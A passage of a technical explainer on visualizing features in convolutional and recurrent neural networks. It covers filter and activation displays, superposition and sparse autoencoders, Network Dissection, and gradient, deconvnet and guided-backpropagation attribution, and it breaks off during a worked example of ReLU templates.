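# Visualizing the features of convolutional and recurrent networks: the mathematics of the displays and what people learn from them

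## What counts as a feature, and what it means to understand one

Feature visualization uses pictures, heatmaps, coloured text and plots to help people find out what the parts of a trained neural network respond to. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Nobody decides in advance what a number in the middle of the chain will stand for, so people have to find out afterwards. Most of the methods were developed for convolutional networks, which process images, and recurrent networks, which read a sequence such as a text one step at a time.

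The approach comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, treat the work on artificial networks as the same method applied in software, in which researchers find the inputs that excite one cell and then infer what the cell detects. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount how Jeffrey Elman, as early as 1991, tracked the internal state of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, date the first displays for convolutional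 networks to 2013.

### Filters, channels and activation maps

A colour image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional filter is a small block of weights, for instance 3 × 3 for each input grid. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the operation: lay the filter over one patch of the input, multiply every weight by the number underneath, add up the products, write down the sum, then slide the filter along and do it again. With a constant $b_c$ and a last step called ReLU, the output of filter $c$ at position $p$ is

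$$a_c(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_c + \sum_m \sum_q w_{c,m}(q)\, u_m(p+q)\Big)$$

where $u_m$ is the $m$-th input grid and $q$ runs over the cells of the filter. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is just $\max(0, z)$: positive sums pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero.

The outputs of one filter form a channel, and the channel's values on one image form its activation map. A 3 × 3 filter that moves one cell at a time over a 5 × 5 input fits in nine places, so the map is 3 × 3. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that reacts to a vertical edge in the top left corner also reacts to one in the bottom right, and the map shows where in the image those edges are.

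Pooling layers then shrink the maps. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window. With windows of 2 × 2 cells and steps of two, this reduces a map to 25% of its original size, as *An Introduction to Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) notes. A small shift of the image then changes the output little, but the next layer doesn't receive information about which of the four cells held the largest value. Any display that traces an activation back to pixels has to deal with that loss.

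A visualization of such a network can target a neuron, which is a channel's output at a single position, or a whole channel, whose outputs are averaged over positions to give one number. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) uses the average. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, also uses whole channels for most of its pictures. Either choice gives a unit, which is one scalar output inside the network, and the unit's value on a given input is its activation.

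### Hidden states, cells and gates

A recurrent network carries a vector, the hidden state $h$, from one step of the sequence to the next, and combines it each time with the new input $x$:

$$h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))$$

In the simplest version, $F$ multiplies both vectors by weight matrices, adds the results and uses tanh to squash every component between −1 and 1. The weights are the same at every step, just as a filter's weights are the same at every position. Each component of $h$ is a unit, and its activations form a curve over time, as a channel's activations form a map over space.

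Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector for that reason, the cell state $c$, along with three gates whose values lie between 0 and 1. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, set out the update, which comes to this:

$$(i, f, o) = \sigma\big(W[x(t); h(t)] + b\big)$$
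$$c(t+1) = f \odot c(t) + i \odot g$$
$$h(t+1) = o \odot \tanh(c(t+1))$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps each gate between 0 and 1, $\odot$ multiplies component by component, and $g$ is candidate new content that the network computes from the same $x(t)$ and $h(t)$. If a cell's forget gate $f$ is 1 and its input gate $i$ is 0, the cell keeps its value until the gates change. Such a cell can stay on from an opening quotation mark to the closing one, and Karpathy and colleagues found one that does. The output gate $o$ sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state.

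### Features, units and directions

A feature is the property of the input that a unit or a direction responds to, such as a vertical edge, a dog's snout, or being inside a quotation. The activations of a layer's $n$ units on input $x$ form a vector $a(x)$. A direction is a weighted combination of these units, with the weights given by a vector $v$ of length one. Its response is the dot product $v \cdot a(x)$, a single number that varies with the input. A single unit is the special case in which $v$ has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere.

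The word has no settled meaning in the field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) counts four things that go by the name: individual neurons, linear directions, elements of a learned dictionary and components of a circuit. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) is more careful than most, and keeps the pattern in the input apart from the vector that encodes it and from the number that measures how strongly the pattern is present. In symbols,

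$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, \phi_i$$

where the feature is whatever $f_i$ measures, and $\phi_i$ is only the direction in which the layer encodes it.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of a feature and found a problem with each. "Any function of the input" is too broad, because it includes cat-plus-car, which looks like a mixture of the features cat and car. "Any property that people understand" is too narrow, because a network might detect a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed yet. They settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. Displays bring back the restriction in the second definition, because viewers can find only properties that people are able to recognize.

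The architecture gives some reason to look for features in single units. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the coordinate axes different from all other directions and encourages features to line up with them during training. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The tanh and the gates of a recurrent network also act component by component, so the same argument applies. The evidence gives only modest support, however. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often look interpretable too, though less often than single units do.

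Many units are also polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so no single picture or phrase fully describes them. *Feature Visualization* shows one in the image classifier GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, fox faces and the bodies of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Only $n$ perpendicular directions fit into $n$ dimensions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that if any two unit vectors may have a dot product of up to $\varepsilon$, the number that fits grows exponentially in $n$, as $e^{\Omega(\varepsilon^2 n)}$. But because these directions overlap, measuring one feature can also pick up part of another.

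Elhage and colleagues showed how features interfere with one another in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranging them as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so reading one feature when only its neighbour is active gives cos 72°, about 0.31, instead of 0. The corners further away give −0.81. ReLU sets the negative value to 0, and a small negative constant added before the ReLU can remove the 0.31. This works only when few features are active together, because the interference adds up. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) expresses this condition as a chain of inequalities, with far fewer active features than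 neurons and far fewer neurons than features. Some neurons must then respond to several features.

That large networks work this way is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic units can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, so finding such a unit does not prove superposition.

If superposition does hold, the thing to display is a direction, and somebody has to find the right ones. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network for this purpose. It takes an activation vector $a$, computes a much longer vector $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} a + b)$, and rebuilds the original as $\hat a = Dz$. Training minimizes

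$$\|a - \hat a\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The second term pushes most of $z$ to zero, so each activation vector becomes a sum of a few columns of $D$. These columns are only candidate feature directions. Barez and colleagues report that in a badly tuned autoencoder 10 to 50% of them rarely activate, and that often fewer than half recur when training starts from a different random seed. A general feature can also fail to activate where a more specific one does. In their example, a feature for words that start with S doesn't activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of it.

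Some features are not directions. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM, to repeat up to nine random symbols. In networks with 512 or 1,024 components in the hidden state, each position in the sequence had its own set of directions, and swapping the values along those directions between two inputs produced the expected output 91% and 100% of the time. The same swaps never worked in the smallest networks, which had 48 and 64 components. These networks stored each position at its own order of magnitude, in layers like an onion's, and an intervention based on this structure worked 83% and 87% of the time. Any direction through such a state crosses several layers, so a plot of one unit or direction would mix several positions.

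### Two questions about one unit

People who look at a display may want to know what a unit responds to in general, or which parts of one input caused a particular activation. To answer the general question, they can collect dataset examples, which are real inputs that activate the unit strongly, or produce a synthetic image by activation maximization, which changes an input by gradient ascent until the unit responds strongly. To answer the second question, they need attribution, which divides the activation among the input's pixels or words. The general question concerns the whole function $x \mapsto a(x)$ from an input to the unit's activation, while attribution concerns the function's value at one input.

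Feature visualization and attribution are easy to confuse, and *Feature Visualization* notes that some authors have used the first term for the second. But they address different questions, and answering one does not settle the other. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds strongly to a photograph of a bird on a branch. The photograph alone doesn't show whether the bird or the branch matters. A heatmap that marks the bird helps with this photograph, but it doesn't show whether the unit would respond to a lizard. Nguyen and colleagues also mention a face unit that turned out to respond to lions' faces as well as people's, which no heatmap of a human portrait could have revealed.

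### What someone who understands a unit can do

"Understanding" is too vague a word to test. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines an explanation of a unit more precisely, as an approximation of the function from input to activation in a form people can use. Someone with a good approximation should be able to use it to do certain things.

One way to show that you understand a unit is to predict which new input will activate it. In the general task, which *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) calls forward simulation, a person is given an explanation and an input and has to work out the model's output. With units, researchers usually show two images and ask which one activates the unit more. The weakness of this format is that people can reach the right answer by ruling out the wrong one, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues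 (2026) confirmed by experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*.

Colin and colleagues instead ask people where the feature fires. Participants see a new image and click on a spot, so they can't find the answer by eliminating a wrong option. However, the score depends on a heatmap of that image, and the heatmap is an attribution with its own errors. When Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with a second attribution method, they got broadly the same ranking of models.

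Predicting how a change to an image will affect a unit is harder. Zimmermann and colleagues took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. The square was placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other, and participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Dogs' eyes and dogs' faces nearly always appear together in photographs, so a person could choose correctly between whole photographs every time without knowing which of the two the unit needs. Covering one of them makes it possible to distinguish a unit that needs the eyes from one that needs the face.

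Last, a person can describe the feature in words. Oikarinen and colleagues use an imaginary "pets" unit to show how a description can be too narrow or too broad. Of six pictures, the unit activates on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Dog" misses the cat, while "animal" also covers the three pictures that don't activate the unit. People who glance at a grid of top images and name what they see check only whether the strongly activating pictures fit the description, so they would find no fault with "animal". A score that accounts for both errors is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either. It is 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 1 for "pet".

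Success at one task does not guarantee success at another. People may be able to predict where a feature fires but have no name for it. A picture of what excites a unit most may not help a person judge inputs that excite it moderately, since, as Zimmermann and colleagues observe, a function's maximum does not determine its other values.

### Faithful and readable

A display can fail these tests because it is unfaithful or because it is hard to read. Faithfulness is the degree to which a display reflects what the network computes on ordinary inputs, and readability is how well a given viewer can understand it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make nearly the same distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is, and complain that researchers keep conflating the two.

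A table of one unit's activations on a million photographs would be perfectly faithful for those photographs, but nobody could read it. Activation maximization without constraints can produce an image that is both unreadable and a poor guide to how the unit responds to ordinary inputs. Nguyen and colleagues show a picture of high-frequency noise that strongly activates a classifier's "bell pepper" output, though people recognize nothing in it and photographs do not look like it. The standard remedy is a prior, an assumption about which images count as natural, which makes the picture readable but may make it unfaithful. *Feature Visualization* warns that the strongest priors give the most photorealistic images but leave it unclear how much of the image came from the network.

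Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a worse case: a heatmap over text that marks random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, even though the map has no connection with the model's computation. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness. That seems correct when people are asked whether an explanation looks right to them. But when people predict an activation, their answers are scored against the network's actual activation, and *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) accepts simulation tasks of this kind as possible evidence of faithfulness. The evidence is still indirect. People can do well from general knowledge of photographs (participants in the covering experiment chose correctly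 60% of the time with no display), and when they do badly, it is unclear whether the display was wrong or merely unreadable.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every display simplifies, so each one is misleading for at least one input. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that we should ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

This suggests that a researcher should first choose the object, whether a unit, a direction or a column of a sparse autoencoder, then decide which of the two questions to ask about it, and then make the display. The researcher should next check the display against the network by computation alone, for instance by erasing the pixels that a heatmap marks as important and measuring whether the activation falls. The test on people should come last, because people who look at an unfaithful display can at best form confident but false beliefs about the network.

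## Looking at filters, activation maps and the inputs that excite a unit

The displays that take the least computation use the trained network directly. A researcher can plot a filter's weights, plot a channel's activation map for one image, or collect the real images that most activate a unit. None of these methods alters an image to raise an activation, so they avoid the noise that optimization can add.

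### A first-layer filter is a picture of its best patch

Write a first-layer filter's weights as a vector $w$ and the pixels of the patch under it as a vector $u$. The filter's weighted sum is then the inner product $w \cdot u$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits its size:

$$w \cdot u \le \|w\|\,\|u\|$$

The two sides are equal only when $u$ is a positive multiple of $w$ (or zero). So among all patches of length 1, the one that excites the filter most is $w/\|w\|$, the filter scaled to length 1. The sum is then $\|w\|$. Adding a constant and applying ReLU cannot reverse the order of two patches, so the scaled filter is still the best patch for the unit. Engineers call this a matched filter.

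Take a 3 × 3 filter for vertical edges:

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squares of the filter's weights add up to 12, so its largest response to a patch of length 1 is √12, about 3.46. The patch that produces this response is dark on the left and bright on the right, with twice as much contrast in the middle row as in the rows above and below.

That patch has negative pixels, which no photograph has. If each pixel must instead lie between 0 and 1, the best choice is 1 wherever the weight is positive and 0 wherever it is negative, and the maximum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The middle column has zero weights, so its pixels can take any value in that range and there are infinitely many best patches. The middle row no longer has extra contrast. (The maximum is larger only because the patch is longer: its length is at least √3.) The two pictures of this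 filter are rather different, entirely because of the constraint. Some constraint is necessary, because doubling a patch doubles the sum.

A filter can be shown as one small colour image by combining its grids of weights for red, green and blue, shifted and scaled so that zero becomes mid-grey. This display suits a first layer with large filters. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 96 first-layer filters of 11 × 11 pixels, and *GaborNet* (Alekseev and Bobe, 2019) shows all of them. A 3 × 3 filter gives only nine pixels, so its numbers are easier to read than its picture.

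### Why first layers look like wavelets

Most of AlexNet's first-layer filters resemble Gabor functions, which are stripes that fade out away from the centre:

$$g(x,y) = e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}\cos\big(\omega(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta) + \psi\big)$$

Here $\theta$ sets the orientation of the stripes, $\omega$ their frequency, $\psi$ their position and $\sigma$ the size of the window. However, *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) reports some learned filters that look like neither Gabor functions nor plain Gaussian blobs.

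Mallat (2016), in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*, offers a reason why such filters are useful. Shifting or bending a picture slightly rarely changes what it shows, so a classifier's internal description of the picture should change only slightly too. Averaging over a window of width $2^J$ achieves this but erases all detail finer than the window. To keep some of that detail, a network can first separate the image by scale and orientation with wavelets, which are short oscillating filters with zero average, and do the averaging afterwards. Wavelet responses swing between positive and negative and would average out to nothing, so a nonlinearity $\rho$, such as the absolute value or ReLU, has to come in between:

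$$\Phi(x) = \rho(x \star \psi_{j,k}) \star \phi_J$$

The star is convolution, $\psi_{j,k}$ is the wavelet at scale $2^j$ and orientation $k$, and $\phi_J$ is the averaging window. Deforming the image slightly has about the same effect as deforming the wavelet slightly, and a short, smooth wavelet hardly changes. If the deformation moves the point $u$ by $g(u)$, then, apart from a small extra term, $\Phi(x)$ changes by at most

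$$C\,\big(2^{-J}\max|g| + \max|\nabla g|\big)\,\|x\|$$

A wide averaging window therefore makes plain shifts nearly harmless, while stretching counts in full.

The averaging still loses information, and a second round of wavelets applied to $\rho(x \star \psi_{j,k})$ recovers part of it. This cascade is called a scattering network, and its filters are not trained. In *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012), it gave the best results of its time on handwritten digits and textures. *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (Oyallon, Mallat and Sifre, 2013) reports that a two-layer version also works well on cluttered photographs of objects. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) reports that ordinary trained networks with early filters restricted to Gabor functions came close to standard accuracy and sometimes exceeded it.

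So oriented wavelets make a good first layer, but training may find them for a reason other than Mallat's. His theory is about architectures and doesn't explain how training sets the weights. There are at least two rival explanations.

Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, think networks learn these filters because of convolution itself. Convolution only scales and shifts a sinusoid, so sinusoids are the natural components for describing what convolutions do. A sinusoid restricted to a small window looks like a Gabor function. If this explanation is right, such filters should appear at every layer, whatever the training images. They fitted Gabor-like functions to all the filters of three networks. In AlexNet the median error was under 0.04 in the first layer and under 0.02 in later ones. For comparison, adding about 6% noise to a perfect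 Gabor-like filter gives an error of 0.04. I would put less weight on the results for the deep layers, though.

Most of those filters consist of 3 × 3 slices, and a formula with adjustable frequency, orientation and width can fit nine numbers fairly easily.

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, tested whether the task matters at all. They split image patches into principal components $u_i$, which correspond roughly to spatial frequencies, and measured the average squared response of the first-layer filters to each one. Networks trained on correct labels and networks trained on random labels had almost the same profile, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.96 on three datasets. Deep networks also performed about as well when their first layer stayed frozen at its random starting values. For a simplified linear network, Chowers and Weiss derived the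 profile

$$e_i \propto \frac{|1-(1-\eta\lambda_i^2)^t|}{\lambda_i}$$

where $\lambda_i^2$ is the strength of component $i$ in the training patches, $\eta$ the step size and $t$ the number of training steps. Labels do not appear in it, yet it matched the profiles of real networks with correlations of about 0.9 or higher.

The profile records how strongly a layer responds to each frequency, and mixing the filters by a rotation does not change it. So this result explains the preferred frequencies better than it explains the stripes of individual filters. Even so, a picture of an edge filter is poor evidence that the classifier needs edges for its task, although it shows exactly what the unit computes.

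### Filters in deeper layers

Filters beyond the first layer cannot be shown as single colour images. A 3 × 3 filter with 256 input channels has 256 grids of weights, but a screen has only three colour channels. Each grid also applies to a channel that itself needs explaining. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument still holds, but the best patch now consists of activations rather than pixels. Activations are never negative after ReLU, so no patch can match the filter's negative weights, and there may be no image that produces activations matching even the positive weights.

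Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, suggest partial remedies. One is to compress the input channels into three factors and show these as red, green and blue, which shows how the weights are laid out in space but not what they mean. Another is to pick the input channels with the largest weights and label each grid with a picture of what that channel responds to. They also made a synthetic image for the weights at each position of a car unit's filter and found window features above wheel features.

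Multiplying the weights of successive layers and reading the result as one big filter can mislead, because it ignores the nonlinearities. Voss and colleagues show this with units that respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Fine texture excites such a unit by one route and inhibits it by another, so the multiplied weights cancel, and an important input seems to have no influence.

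### Activation maps

An activation map is the right display for seeing where in one image a channel responds. To make one, you run the image through the network, enlarge the channel's grid of activations to the size of the image and lay it on top.

How precisely the map locates anything depends on the receptive field, which is the region of the image that can affect one cell. If layer $l$ has filters of width $k_l$ and moves them $s_l$ cells at a time (its stride), the width of the receptive field grows as

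$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, s_1 s_2 \cdots s_{l-1}, \qquad r_0 = 1$$

Pooling layers also widen the receptive field. AlexNet begins with filters of width 11 and stride 4, followed by pooling of width 3 and stride 2, filters of width 5, the same pooling again, and three layers of filters of width 3. The receptive field grows from 11 pixels to 19, 51, 67, 99, 131 and finally 163. Each cell in the last of these layers can therefore depend on a region more than half as wide as the 224-pixel image. Neighbouring cells are 16 image pixels apart in each direction, so the smooth outline of an enlarged map comes from interpolation.

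A bright spot on a dog's head thus means that something in a large window around the head activated the channel, possibly the eyes, the fur or the collar. After ReLU, a cell just below the threshold and a strongly inhibited cell both show as zero. If the software scales each map to its own maximum, a faint response also looks as bright as a strong one, so maps meant for comparison need a common scale.

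Activation maps can be added together. Some networks average each channel's map and compute the score of a class as a weighted sum of the averages. With $P$ cells per map and weights $v_c$, the order of the sums can be swapped:

$$\sum_c v_c\, \frac{1}{P}\sum_p a_c(p) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \Big(\sum_c v_c\, a_c(p)\Big)$$

The bracket on the right is a class activation map, one of the methods in Grün and colleagues' taxonomy. Apart from any constant, it divides the score exactly among the cells of the last layer, but each cell has a large receptive field.

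### Dataset examples

For a deep unit, dataset examples are the simplest way to find out what it responds to in general. To collect them:

1. Run a large and varied set of images through the network.
2. Record the unit's activation on each. For a channel, use either its average or its largest value over positions.
3. Sort the images and keep the top $k$, often between nine and fifteen.
4. Crop each one to the receptive field of the most active cell, or highlight that region.

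In step 2, averaging favours images that the pattern fills, such as a close-up of fur, while taking the largest value favours images with a very strong response at one spot. The result also depends on the collection, since the input that excites a unit most may be missing from it.

The top images are all real, so the network could encounter images like them. But they can't separate things that usually appear together, like the bird and its branch. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to curves of a particular orientation. Many of the unit's top images are clocks, and someone who saw only those might call it a clock detector. Simple drawings of curves showed that the unit responds to the curve itself, with activations up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs.

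The top images also show only one end of the unit's range. Cammarata and colleagues sampled images from the whole range, including the negative values that ReLU would remove. The strongest activations came from clear curves of the right orientation, and weak ones from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines, and the most negative values from curves turned by more than 45°. These negative values show that a curve in the wrong orientation suppresses the unit, which the top images could not reveal.

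Strong activations are not typical, since the unit is active in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Images that activated the unit strongly nearly always contained a curve, but they were so rare that most images with curves activated it weakly or not at all. But counting cases may be the wrong measure, because a barely active unit has little effect on the next layer. When each case is weighted by its activation, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total.

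Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45% of the unit's total activation to labelling errors and noise, and they found faint curves in many of these images with an attribution display. That display multiplies the previous layer's activations by the unit's own weights, so it tends to bring out curve-like parts whenever there are any, which makes it weaker evidence than the drawings. Still, viewers who saw only a grid of nine clear curves would not have known that nearly half of the activation needed a separate explanation.

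Sampling images across the range of activations is therefore the better default for learning how a unit behaves on ordinary inputs, as *Feature Visualization* also points out. The images that activate the unit most are enough for a first guess. Experiments are needed to determine how well people can predict a unit's behavior from either kind of display.

### Network Dissection

Looking through examples is slow, and viewers may see what they expect. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated the job by comparing activation maps with images in which people had already marked the objects. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues), followed the same year.

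Their dataset, Broden, combines several collections and covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. For each channel $k$ (they call a channel a unit), the method goes as follows:

1. Compute the activation map on every image, and find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of all the values exceed.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and mark the pixels where it reaches $T_k$. Call this region $M_k(x)$.
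3. For each concept $c$, compare $M_k(x)$ with the region $L_c(x)$ that people labelled, using

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

4. Give the channel the label with the highest score, and count it as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

This is the same ratio as in the "pets" unit example, but with pixels instead of pictures. To compare layers or networks, Bau and colleagues count unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

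A cutoff of 0.04 is low, since two equally large regions reach it when just under 8% of each overlaps. But two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score only about 0.0025. The best detectors of buses and aeroplanes scored above 0.25. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cutoff changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

To validate the labels, they asked people whether each label described most of a unit's top image patches. The units came from AlexNet trained to recognize scenes, and the test covered only units that people had found interpretable. The raters also judged descriptions written by other people. Zhou and colleagues give the full results, of which these are the main ones:

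| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour | Texture | Object | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

Early layers mainly detect colours and textures, while late layers mainly detect objects. Among architectures, ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, though Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this count tends to favour large networks. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on single objects, perhaps because recognizing a kitchen involves recognizing the things in it. A network trained to colour grey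 photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no colour.

A unit's label can change while much of the underlying feature stays the same. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on objects and trained it further on scenes. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 kept their label and 117 changed, including one that went from white dogs to waterfalls. In all but eight of the units that changed, the old and new concepts had something in common, most often shape or texture. "White dog" was probably never a full description of that unit's feature, though it may have been a fair summary of the unit's behaviour on one set of images.

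Bau and colleagues also used the method to test whether single units are special. They applied a random rotation $Q$ to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, which made each new unit a mixture of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it with $Q^T$. Yet the number of unique detectors fell by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it less. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that the rotated units were about as useful to the network. After they retrained the layers above, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

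This is good evidence that individual units match human concepts better than random directions do. It doesn't show that they are the best directions, since nobody searched for better ones. The experiment also helps explain why earlier researchers who looked at top images saw no difference between units and random directions. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images of a random mixture looked perfectly consistent, and only the score over the whole dataset showed that the match was worse.

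Network Dissection has a similar problem because it too uses only the top 0.5% of activations. Zhou and colleagues varied this threshold for two units, one labelled as a detector of paintings and the other of horses. With a looser threshold, the best label for both was "brown". The original labels and "brown" are both correct, but at different levels of activation. The best label changes partly because, when the marked region covers 0.5% of the pixels, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of them cannot score above 0.04, even if it includes every marked pixel. A strict threshold therefore favours small, specific things over common colours, and this effect is separate from the statistical bias that any hard cutoff introduces.

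The method's greatest limitation is its fixed vocabulary. A unit that responds to the corner of a room gets a low score or a wrong label, because Broden has no such concept. A unit that responds to the legs of wooden stools overlaps too little with "chair" to count as a chair detector. People described one unit as responding to windows, while the method labelled it "chequered". A low score may mean only that the right word is missing. Missing words are most common in the first layer, where people accepted 37% of the automatic labels. Broden has colours and textures but no edges at a given angle, so the method does worst on these first-layer filters, even though people can read them directly from their weights.

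## Tracing an activation back to pixels with gradients

We can look for the parts of an image that activated a unit, such as a bird or a branch, with little compute by sending a signal backwards through the network from the unit to the image and plotting the value that arrives at each pixel. The gradient display, the deconvolutional network (deconvnet) and guided backpropagation all do this. They treat convolution and pooling identically and differ only in how they pass the signal through a ReLU, which largely determines whether the picture depends on the chosen unit.

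### Three ways back through a ReLU

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, whose score for a class is $w \cdot x + b$. There the size of each entry of $w$ shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network's score is not linear, but close to a particular image $x_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it:

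$$S(x) \approx S(x_0) + w \cdot (x - x_0), \qquad w = \nabla S(x_0)$$

The gradient $w$ has one entry for each colour channel of each pixel, which gives the rate at which the score changes as that channel's value changes. Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each entry, keep the largest of the three at each pixel and show the result as a grey image. A small change to a bright pixel can affect the score more than an equally small change to a dark one. The same method works for any unit's activation as well as for class scores.

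Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, produces $w$ in one backward pass. The pass starts with a signal of 1 at the chosen unit and 0 at all the others in its layer. At a convolution, each output's signal goes to the inputs under the filter, after multiplication by the filter's weights. At a max-pooling layer, the whole signal goes to the cell that held the largest value. At a ReLU, the signal passes if the input was positive in the forward pass and stops otherwise, because a slight change to a negative input leaves the output at zero.

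Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted instead to undo the layers one by one and reconstruct the pattern that had caused an activation. Their deconvnet records the position of each pooling maximum in a "switch" so that it can put the signal back in the right cell, and then applies the flipped filters. Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that both steps are the same as in backpropagation. At the ReLUs, however, the deconvnet sets negative signals to zero regardless of the forward values. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that since the network's activations are never negative, the reconstructed ones shouldn't be either.

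Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, imposes both conditions. Suppose that three ReLUs had forward values $y = (3, -1, 2)$ and that the signal arriving from above is $R = (-2, 4, 5)$:

| Display | The signal passes where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $y > 0$ | (−2, 0, 5) |
| Deconvnet | $R > 0$ | (0, 4, 5) |
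| Guided backpropagation | $y > 0$ and $R > 0$ | (0, 0, 5) |

The −2 means that a stronger activation at that ReLU would weaken the chosen unit. Only the gradient keeps this negative evidence. The 4 belongs to a ReLU that was inactive on this image, and only the deconvnet passes it back. Springenberg and colleagues state that neither the deconvnet nor their own method computes a true gradient.

### The template

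For a ReLU network, Simonyan and colleagues' approximation is actually exact in a region around almost every input. Each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 if it is active and by 0 if it isn't. As long as none of them switches, the network is a fixed chain of multiplications and additions, and a unit's value is

$$f(x) = A(x) \cdot x + b(x)$$

Let $W_l$ be the weight matrix of layer $l$, and $D_l(x)$ a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. Then

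$$A(x) = W_L\, D_{L-1}(x)\, W_{L-1} \cdots D_1(x)\, W_1$$

where $W_L$ is the single row of weights leading to the unit. The vector $A(x)$ is the template, and it equals the gradient.

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to see how templates change:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

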